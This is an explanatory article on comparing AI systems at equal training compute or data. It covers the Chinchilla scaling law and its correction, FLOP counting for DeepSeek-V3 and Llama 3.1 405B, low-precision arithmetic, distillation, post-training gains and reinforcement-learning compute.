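# Comparing AI systems at equal compute or data, and the problem of unequal input quality

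## What it means to compare AI systems at equal inputs

Comparing AI systems at equal inputs separates two reasons why one system may outperform another. Its developer may have used more computing power, more data or a larger model, or may have got more out of the same amount. The comparison is fair only if the inputs are of equal quality, just as yield per hectare ranks farmers fairly only where the soil is equally good. Most of the recent evidence, and most of the vocabulary, comes from work on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

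### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. To set these numbers, a developer trains the model by running it over a large body of text, called the corpus. After each batch of tokens, a procedure called an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable.

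Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, a rule of thumb gives

C ≈ 6ND

Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token during prediction. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this estimate with a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate. The estimate is therefore fairly accurate, though a FLOP on one chip or at one numerical precision may not be equivalent to a FLOP on another chip or at another precision.

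Two common measures of a model's output are loss and benchmark scores. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. Lower is better, and two losses are comparable only on the same text split into the same tokens. A benchmark score is the share of right answers on a fixed set of questions or tasks. It is closer to what people want from a model, but its range is limited, since guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions and no model can score above 100%.

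### The scaling law

Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even with perfect training. B/D^β is the added loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the data grow.

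In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper, refitted the formula, and found that the published coefficients were inaccurate.

| Coefficient | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
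| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

Part of the error came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The larger error arose because the fitting program stopped before it had found the best values, as the original team has confirmed. The original coefficients imply that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with the team's two other methods.

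The formula takes its usual name from Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while its predecessor Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, their training took 5.9 × 10^23 and 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, close enough that the team treats the budgets as equal. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives penalties of about 0.08 for size and 0.08 for data. For Gopher, they are about 0.05 and 0.13, so the predicted losses are 1.97 and 2.00. These losses are close, and the same company trained both models with roughly equal compute, but Chinchilla was more capable. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

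*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run, and this choice puts them at a disadvantage in comparisons at equal training compute.

The form of the equation can be improved. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a variant that links the parameter and data terms. The variant predicts better in most of the paper's tests, and on one set of runs its error in extrapolating to larger models is about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. A bigger limitation here is that D counts tokens, and no variable in the formula represents their quality. Quality affects the fitted constants instead, so each set of constants holds for only one corpus. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling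 Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fits in which the constant E is 1.37 for the Cosmopedia corpus and 2.40 for RedPajama. This doesn't show that Cosmopedia is the better training material, since a low E may only mean that the text is easy to predict.

### From loss to scores

Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute, rising steeply in the middle of their range and slowly near the top. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason. Let L be the loss above the floor E. The probability of getting one token right is then roughly e^(−L), and the probability of getting all T tokens of an answer right is e^(−LT), under the simplifying assumption that tokens are independent. Once errors are rare, the error rate is close to LT, so halving it means halving L, which takes about 90 times the compute at Chinchilla-like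 exponents.

This makes percentage points a bad unit for comparing systems. The usual repair is to use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score p, which straightens a standard sigmoid into a line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, build on this. They place many benchmarks on one capability scale, and model capability as a straight line in log compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

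Here k is the return to compute, and b represents the model's "algorithmic quality". *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) similarly assumes that model families (models of different sizes that one developer trained in nearly the same way) differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

### Efficiency as a sideways shift

If capability rises along such a line, a better training method moves the line to the left, so developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) states the convention that one algorithm is twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute.

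The size of the shift is called the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures the performance of a model trained with compute C, both with and without the improvement, then estimates the training compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match the improved one. The gain is C′/C. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, and is always relative to a stated baseline. For example, a training run of 10^24 FLOP with a gain of 5 has an effective compute of 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

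The size of a gain also depends on the benchmark, so any single figure for a system's efficiency reflects a choice of test. The same paper estimates that the human-feedback training behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, improved instruction following as much as increasing compute more than 3,900-fold would have. On some other language tests the equivalent increase was more than 130-fold, and on many more there was no gain.

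### A worked example

Suppose system A scores 60% on a benchmark after 10^24 FLOP of training, and system B scores 70% after 10^25. Suppose also that ten times the compute adds 0.8 to the log-odds of a correct answer on this benchmark.

A's log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and B's are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, a gap of 0.44. Closing that gap with A's training method would take 0.44/0.8 = 0.55 of a tenfold increase in compute, or a factor of 10^0.55, about 3.6. So A's developer could have reached 70% with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, where B's developer needed 10^25. A is therefore about 10/3.6 = 2.8 times as efficient as B, although it scores lower.

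The result depends heavily on the slope k, assumed here to be 0.8 for a benchmark that responds more steeply to compute than WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate k on WinoGrande from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and the average is about 0.39 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. At that slope, B would be about 1.4 times as efficient as A. The two systems tie at a slope of 0.44, and the estimates for individual Llama generations range from about 0.28 to 0.46, so an error in the slope can reverse the ranking.

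### What the 2.8 contains

If the slope is correct, the 2.8 is the part of A's performance that remains after adjusting for compute, and several quite different things could explain it.

Better methods can reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that moving from the older advice on model size to Chinchilla's cut that compute by a factor of two to four at the largest scales of the time. A better corpus could produce a gain of this size with no change of method. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, argues in a newsletter essay that much of what the field calls algorithmic progress may be better data, though it concedes that the numbers do not clearly support this.

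A's developer may instead have trained it on material resembling the benchmark. If that accounts for nine of A's 60 points, A has no advantage left. Enough uncounted compute would also erase the advantage. Developers often train a model on the outputs of a larger one, and they rarely include the larger model's training compute in the smaller one's total. If A's total omits 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, its true total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the two systems are equally efficient.

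Forecasters care whether a gain came from a better method, skill at one benchmark's questions, or a larger model. They use the rate of improvement to turn a projection of budgets into a projection of capability. Epoch AI's essay, which collects published rates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year, ties the figure to when developers might build human-level AI, how soon rivals catch up with a leading laboratory, and whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a runaway acceleration. Fogelson and colleagues add that if developers on small budgets soon match the frontier, regulators may need the compliance of many actors, or enforcement in the hardware itself. A better method can spread to such developers through a paper or a departing employee, but skill at one benchmark's questions is of little use to anyone else, and a gain from a larger model requires someone to pay for that model.

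### Confounding and measurement error

A confounder varies with the input and also affects capability, so an analyst attributes its effect to the input. Suppose developers with ten times the compute also tend to have better corpora, which add 0.3 to the log-odds. Someone who plots scores against compute will find a slope of 1.1 instead of the 0.8 due to compute alone, and will estimate A's advantage over B as 4.0 instead of 2.8. If corpus quality were unrelated to compute, differences in data would scatter the points around the line without changing its slope.

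The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher was meant to isolate the balance between parameters and tokens, but Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser, a higher-precision copy of its parameters during training and a slightly different mix of sources. In a side test on a model of 680 million parameters, the new optimiser and higher precision clearly beat Gopher's set-up. The case for the new balance still holds because it also rests on the 400 smaller runs, but an unknown part of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher came from the other changes. The same problem affects comparisons across the history of AI, because compute grew while methods improved. Epoch AI's summary of the 2024 study lists this among the reasons why the contributions of compute and methods are hard to separate. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues took their slope from within Llama generations, where the recipe and the data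 stay the same.

Measurement error is a different fault, in which the recorded input differs from the input the developer used. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found three possible readings of the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper, up to 15.2% apart, and showed that choosing among them barely changes the fitted coefficients. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the coefficient A but not the exponent α. Random noise mostly widened the uncertainty and slightly lowered α. Errors that grew or shrank with model size seriously distorted the fit by changing α.

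Better records correct measurement error but not confounding, since one could know exactly how much compute A and B used and still not know whose corpus was better. When a model is trained on a larger model's outputs, the larger model's uncounted compute is a measurement error, which would cancel in a comparison if every developer left out the same proportion. However, Epoch AI suspects that training on another model's outputs matters less for the most advanced models than for the rest. If so, the missing compute varies with size and biases the slope much as a confounder would.

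## Counting training compute across different hardware

Errors in counting compute do the most damage when they vary with model size, so it matters how an analyst arrives at the count. There are two ways to do it. The model count is the 6ND rule, which needs only parameters and tokens. The hardware count starts from the chips:

C ≈ chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

A chip's peak is the speed in the manufacturer's specification. No training run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that goes into operations the model needs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports utilisation for Llama 3.1 405B of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% when Meta moved to much longer sequences of text. The same model on the same type of chip can therefore have different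 utilisation at different stages of training.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Analysts can check the two counts against each other for Llama 3.1 405B and for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because both developers published the number of parameters, training tokens and chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour).

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, called its active parameters, on any one token. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters on every token. The N in 6ND should be the active parameter count, and *UberWeb* (2026) follows this convention in its compute estimates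 for open models.

The programmer Simon Willison reports that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA altered to comply with regulations. The H800 has slower links between chips, but the changes Zhao and colleagues describe do not affect its speed at 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

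| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Model count (6ND) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |
| Chip time × 16-bit peak | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Implied utilisation at 16-bit peak | 33% | 35% |
| Implied utilisation at 8-bit peak | 17% | 17% |

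Training Llama took 11.5 times as many operations and 11.1 times as many chip-hours as training DeepSeek-V3, so the two methods give nearly the same ratio here.

Meta trained Llama in 16-bit arithmetic, so its relevant utilisation figure is 35%, not the 17% based on the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit and the rest at higher precision, so its true figure lies between 17% and 33%. The two companies appear to have used their chips about equally well if the 16-bit peak is used for both models, but DeepSeek appears to have done half as well as Meta if the 8-bit peak is used for DeepSeek alone.

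Dividing training operations by chip time gives the rate each chip achieved, without requiring a choice of peak. DeepSeek's chips averaged about 327 trillion useful operations per second each, and Meta's about 341 trillion. So 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak, did not give DeepSeek a higher rate than Meta. Zhao and colleagues describe several obstacles that slowed DeepSeek's training. The links between chips in a server run at 400 gigabytes per second on DeepSeek's H800s, compared with 900 on Meta's H100s. Up to 20 of the processing units on each chip were busy with communication instead of arithmetic. Rescaling 8-bit results also took time.

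### What the 6ND rule leaves out

Llama's implied utilization of 35% is below the 38% to 43% that Meta reports. Some of the gap is probably lost time, since Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone. The rest may be because the model-based compute count is too low.

Language models use an operation called attention to compare each token with others in its context, the stretch of text they process at once. The compute required for attention depends on the length of the context as well as the size of the model. The 6ND rule leaves this compute out. NVIDIA's figure for Llama 3.1 405B is 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per training sequence of 8,192 tokens, or about 2.65 × 10^12 per token. That is 9% more than the rule gives, and it raises the implied utilisation to 38%.

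The omission is proportionally larger for small models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, *UberWeb* uses the 6ND rule to get 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 9.46 × 10^23, 31% more. A common estimate of attention compute per token is 12 × layers × width × context length. Adding this for all training tokens raises the 6ND figure to about 9.1 × 10^23, so attention probably explains most of the difference. For OLMo 2 models, the figures in *Scaling with Collapse* exceed the 6ND estimate by 27% at 1 billion parameters, 20% at 13 billion and 13% at 32 billion. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this kind of error, which shrinks as models get larger, distorts a fitted exponent.

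An estimate that includes attention can also be wrong if the analyst uses the wrong context length. *Scaling with Collapse* puts the training compute of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B at 8.58 × 10^24 FLOP, while the 6ND rule gives 1.5 × 10^24. The attention formula yields roughly the higher number if every training token had a context of 131,072 tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mainly on contexts of about 8,000 tokens and extended them to 128,000 only in a later stage. If Alibaba did something similar, the higher estimate is several times too large.

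### When hardware confounds a comparison

A fast chip and a slow one get essentially the same answer when they multiply two numbers at the same precision. If training compute is measured in FLOP, a faster chip therefore changes how long training takes and what it costs, but hardly changes capability per operation.

Measuring training compute in chip-hours, energy or dollars mixes hardware efficiency into the result. Suppose Meta had trained the same Llama model on A100s instead of their successor, the H100. A100s have a bit under a third of the H100's 16-bit speed, so at the same utilisation, training would have taken about 98 million chip-hours instead of 31 million. The model would be just as capable but would look less than a third as efficient per chip-hour.

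Dollar figures also depend on the price of a chip-hour. The $5.576 million that Willison quotes as the estimated cost of training DeepSeek-V3 is exactly $2 for each of its 2.788 million chip-hours, so it adds no information about the training run beyond the chip-hours. Prices also change over time. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that computing performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Over five years that compounds to a factor of 3.7, and a per-dollar comparison would inflate the newer system's apparent efficiency by that factor.

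Some software improvements also raise capability per chip-hour without changing capability per FLOP. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the models they were built on. Nine of them are faster ways of doing mathematically equivalent work. Testing these nine took a negligible number of operations, because confirming the result doesn't require training a whole model. Such innovations should count in a forecast of what a budget will buy, but not in a measure of software efficiency per operation.

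Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020), in *On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models*, judged that nobody could completely separate the effects of parallel computing, better architectures and larger corpora. Counting compute in FLOP removes chip speed from the comparison, but differences between the corpora remain.

Hardware can still indirectly affect capability per FLOP. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and may find a better training recipe. Barnett's data suggest this advantage is limited, since researchers could have developed about half of the catalogued innovations on no more than eight H100s. But he counts only published experiments, and the failed attempts behind them may have needed much more compute.

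### Low-precision arithmetic

Precision is the main exception to the rule that an operation is worth the same on any chip. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit number and allows twice the peak speed, but it is less precise, and rounding errors can build up over a long training run.

Before training V3, DeepSeek's engineers trained earlier models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters in 8-bit and compared them with 16-bit training. Zhao and colleagues report a relative accuracy loss below 0.25%. At this scale, even small improvements in loss take substantial compute. If the figure refers to training loss, making up a 0.25% difference for a model like Chinchilla would take roughly a fifth more compute under the corrected scaling law. This is an upper limit, and the true amount may be much smaller. Even the upper limit is well below the factor of two that 8-bit arithmetic offers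 in peak speed.

The tests suggest that an 8-bit operation contributed nearly as much to training as a 16-bit one. Counting it as half an operation, because the chip can do two 8-bit operations in the time of one 16-bit operation, would bring chip speed back into a measure meant to exclude it. This would cut DeepSeek-V3's total to as little as 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and make the model look up to twice as efficient.

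The small loss also depended on DeepSeek's software. When the H100 and related chips add up 8-bit products, they keep only 13 fraction bits of the running total. DeepSeek compensated by accumulating results at higher precision and by giving each small block of numbers its own scale. A developer who skipped these steps could see a larger loss, and a chip that accumulates more precisely would need fewer of them.

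Number formats with the same number of bits can give different training accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested a logarithmic format for data sent between chips, using dense models of about 7 billion parameters. At 8 bits it gave better training accuracy than either standard 8-bit format, and at 10 bits it was about as good as 16-bit. They did not adopt it because converting the numbers could have added 50% to 100% to the communication overhead on existing chips.

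### Active parameters and designs that suit a chip

Training compute is easy to miscount for mixture-of-experts models because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Putting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters into the 6ND rule gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times the correct figure and more than Llama 3.1 405B's training compute. Willison describes Llama as the smaller model, based on a total of 685 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3. Llama does store fewer parameters, but it uses 11 times as many per token.

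The experts that a token skips still hold what the model learned from other tokens, so a mixture-of-experts model can store far more than a dense model of equal training compute. It also needs more memory and more traffic between chips, and a FLOP count includes neither. Zhao and colleagues say that such models match or beat dense ones with about a tenth of the compute, but their comparison of DeepSeek's models with Qwen and Llama doesn't isolate the effect of the experts, because the models also differ in corpus and training recipe. Meta could have used experts too, but it chose a dense design because it expected training to be more stable.

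DeepSeek also adapted its model to the H800. In each mixture-of-experts layer of V3, the router sends each token to eight of 256 experts, and those 256 are split across eight servers. Links between servers are about four times slower than links within a server, so DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. This lowers the maximum number of times a token crosses the slow links in each layer from eight to four.

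This restriction saves time, but it also narrows the router's choice of experts, which may reduce capability per operation. A developer with faster links could relax it. DeepSeek-V3's efficiency per FLOP therefore partly reflects a compromise made to suit one chip, even though FLOP is the unit least sensitive to hardware.

### H100 equivalents

Analysts who add up different chips often convert them to H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's. Barnett, for example, treats 5,000 trillion operations per second as either 5 H100s or 16 A100s, which makes an A100 worth about 0.31 of an H100.

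That ratio uses 16-bit speed. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so for a developer training in 8-bit, the H100's advantage could be twice as large, and the 16 A100s would equal about 2.5 H100s. The conversion also ignores memory and the links between chips. By peak speed, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s equal 2,048 H100s, but the links inside each H800 server have less than half the bandwidth of those in an H100 server, and DeepSeek had to design its model around them. H100 equivalents measure only the peak speed of a stock of chips, so an analyst estimating training compute also needs to know how long the chips ran and at what utilisation.

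### Models with undisclosed compute

The figures that either method requires are not public for most of the leading models of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not publish parameters, training tokens or chip-hours for o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barnett catalogued only innovations in open models, whose developers had described their training in detail. He notes that companies may not want to reveal their hardware capabilities.

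DeepSeek-V3 shows how far off an outside estimate can be. Suppose an outsider knew the 2.788 million chip-hours but not the size of the model, and assumed a utilisation of 30% to 45%. The estimate would be 3.0 to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP using the 16-bit peak, or 6.0 to 8.9 × 10^24 using the 8-bit peak. The model count is 3.3 × 10^24, so a reasonable-looking guess could be 2.7 times too high. An error of that size would nearly erase system A's 2.8-fold advantage in the earlier worked example. For a closed model, the outsider usually has to guess the chip-hours too, and compute spent on teacher models or reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty.

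These errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Barnett points out that companies with closed models often work at the largest scales, so the guesses are concentrated at the top of the compute range. If these guesses are consistently too high, capability will seem to rise more slowly with compute than it does, and if they are too low, it will seem to rise faster.

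## Teacher models, post-training and inference as uncounted compute

A complete record of a model's main training run can still leave out most of the compute behind the model. The 6ND rule estimates the compute for one run on one corpus. It excludes the compute used by any larger model that wrote or labelled part of the corpus, by any later training, and by the finished model during testing.

The compute count for DeepSeek-V3, for example, covers only its own training run. But according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from a version of its reasoning model R1 that it had built on the older V2.5. The count excludes the compute that went into that version of R1.

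### What a student model inherits

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the fullest form, the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's probability for every possible next token. This provides more information at each position than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. In a simpler form, synthetic data, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it in the usual way. Both forms use the teacher's compute to produce the student's training data, but 6ND omits that compute because it counts the student's tokens as if they were ordinary text.

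An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. If 97% counts as a match, the compute-equivalent gain is about 33. But when BERT's own training is included, DistilBERT used about 103% of BERT's compute and performed slightly worse.

Developers can also use synthetic data to target the subjects they care about, by having a teacher model write explanations and exercises on them. Epoch AI's example is Phi, Microsoft's series of small models trained partly on text from larger ones. A Phi model's efficiency therefore reflects both the teacher's compute and the developer's choice of subjects, and knowing the teacher's exact compute would not be enough to separate their effects.

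Distillation is now common. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gemma and Gemini, NVIDIA's Minitron and Apple's AFM among the model families that have benefited from it. Epoch AI speculates that OpenAI may have partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5.

### Why a cheaper copy is not a bigger budget

Suppose a developer's largest run used 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP to distil the result into a student that is nearly as capable. The compute-equivalent gain is about 33. By the definition of effective compute, a new 10^25 FLOP run with the same method should match an old-style run of 3.3 × 10^26, but it won't, because the method needs a teacher at roughly that level, which the developer doesn't have. Epoch AI writes in a note that distillation shifts the curve to the left but doesn't give access to higher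 capabilities with the same 10^25 FLOP.

Busbridge and colleagues tested distillation with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. In the scaling law they fitted, the teacher's size and data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, and a student with unlimited parameters and data ends up at that same loss. Some students in the experiments did beat their teachers, so the teacher's loss isn't a strict limit. Ordinary training always overtook distillation once the student had enough compute or tokens.

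They also found that beyond a certain point, a better teacher produces a worse student, because the teacher becomes too hard for the student to imitate. A gain of 33 for one teacher and student is therefore weak evidence of what another pair would gain.

A teacher can still help a developer reach new capabilities. If the teacher reasons at length before answering, its solutions will often be better than its quick answers, and a student trained on those solutions may outperform the teacher when the teacher answers quickly. DeepSeek's use of R1 to train V3 may have worked this way. The compute the teacher used for reasoning then also counts toward the student's training compute.

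### How to charge for the teacher

Busbridge and colleagues give a formula for the full cost of a distilled model. With the approximations used so far, it becomes

C ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

Here S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The student's own training takes 6·N_S·D_S operations, running the teacher over the student's tokens takes 2·N_T·D_S, and training the teacher takes 6·N_T·D_T. (The paper uses a more exact count, because attention is a large part of the work in small models with long contexts.)

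Suppose a student of 8 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens, with a teacher of 70 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion.

| What the analyst counts | Total FLOP | Multiple of the student's own run |
|---|---|---|
| Student's run only | 9.6 × 10^22 | 1 |
| Student's run and running the teacher | 3.8 × 10^23 | 3.9 |
| The same, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.0 × 10^24 | 10 |
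| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 6.7 × 10^24 | 70 |

Just running the teacher takes nearly three times as much compute as training the student whenever the teacher is much more than three times the student's size, unless the developer can reuse stored outputs. With synthetic data, the total also includes the compute used to generate text that the developer discarded.

One remedy is to exclude distilled models, as Ho and colleagues did in 2025 because compute from distillation or synthetic data could distort the relationship between capability and the compute of the final run. Among the frontier models that remained, the compute needed for a given capability still fell about sixfold a year. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, also claims a gain of more than tenfold on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, without distillation or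 synthetic data. Teachers are therefore unlikely to explain all of the measured progress. But exclusion only removes models whose developers disclosed a teacher, so a developer that looks unusually efficient may have used one without disclosing it.

Adding all of the teacher's compute to the student's gives the total needed to build the student from nothing. When Busbridge and colleagues did this for a single student, the student was always worse than one trained in the ordinary way with the same total compute. However, their teachers and students all learned from one English web corpus. A commercial teacher may also have learned from private data and human feedback, and its student inherits some of the benefit, which adding FLOP doesn't account for.

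Dividing the teacher's training compute among its students is fair to a developer that distils a family of models from one teacher. But the compute attributed to each student would then fall whenever the developer released another student of the same teacher. And if the teacher is also a commercial product with millions of users, it's unclear how much of its training compute should count toward any student.

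How much of the teacher's compute to count depends on what is being forecast. The total should include all of it when estimating the compute needed to reach a new level of capability. To forecast how soon a rival could match an existing model, it is better to count only the student's training run and the compute used to run the teacher, provided that the rival can get access to a teacher someone else has already trained.

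### Post-training: small bills, large gains

Post-training covers everything a developer does to a model after the main training run on text. Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains for more than a dozen techniques that improve a finished model, some of which involve no training. Most of the gains were above 5, meaning the technique improved the model as much as using more than five times the training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

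| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
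| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training that checker on human ratings of each step | about 8 more on a maths benchmark | about 0.001% | unchanged |
| LATS (an agent that searches through possible solutions) | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |

Adding the one-time compute to the training total would barely change it, so the important missing inputs are mostly of other kinds. The step-by-step ratings took a great deal of human labour, which the paper doesn't price. Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations depended on a teacher model whose training can't be part of the 2.5%. The largest gain in the table required 200 times as much compute per answer.

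The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and say they have low confidence in individual figures. They estimated many of the gains by finding a small model that, with the technique, beats a larger one without it. For example, step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM on two maths benchmarks by more than growing it to 540 billion parameters would have, which gives a gain of about 9. But both sizes of PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, which is far too few for the larger one by the Chinchilla rule. A model with a better balance of parameters and data could have matched the larger one's score with less than nine times the smaller one's compute, so the true gain may be smaller.

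### Reasoning models

The most important recent advance in post-training is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training raises the probability of the kinds of attempts that succeeded.

In the Epoch AI essay on reasoning models (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more training compute non-reasoning models would have needed to match early reasoning models. They fitted an S-curve of benchmark score against training compute for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to compare GPT-4o with its reasoning counterpart, o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1. Across benchmarks and model pairs, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central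 value of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could compare both modes with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attribute roughly half of the gain to training and half to thinking time. Because the gains multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean about threefold from each. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the "training" half is probably extra inference. Turning on extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20 times.

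The estimate also depends on guesses about which models are counterparts, and on a curve subject to the confounding described earlier. Later GPT models also had better methods, so the curve may understate the gain from reasoning. The gain also varies by task. About 10% of the benchmarks with suitable model pairs showed essentially no improvement, while performance on competition maths improved greatly.

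### How reinforcement learning scales

Early reasoning training used little compute, but this is a poor guide to later models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page says that for GPT-5, OpenAI focused on scaling post-training on a smaller model, and that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5. An analyst who applies 6ND only to the main run will miss a larger share of such a model's compute.

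The compute used in reinforcement learning is also harder to count. A model with N parameters generates its own training text, which takes about 2N operations per token, and learning from that text takes about 6N more. Attempts that the developer discards still take about 2N per token. To estimate the total, an outsider would need to know how many problems there were, how many attempts the model made and how long those attempts were.

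Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how performance grows with this kind of training. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), gives the curve they fitted:

r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here r is the success rate after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, r₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how sharply performance rises around that point. If B is 1, the model has made 80% of its possible gain when C is four times C_mid and 90% when C is nine times C_mid.

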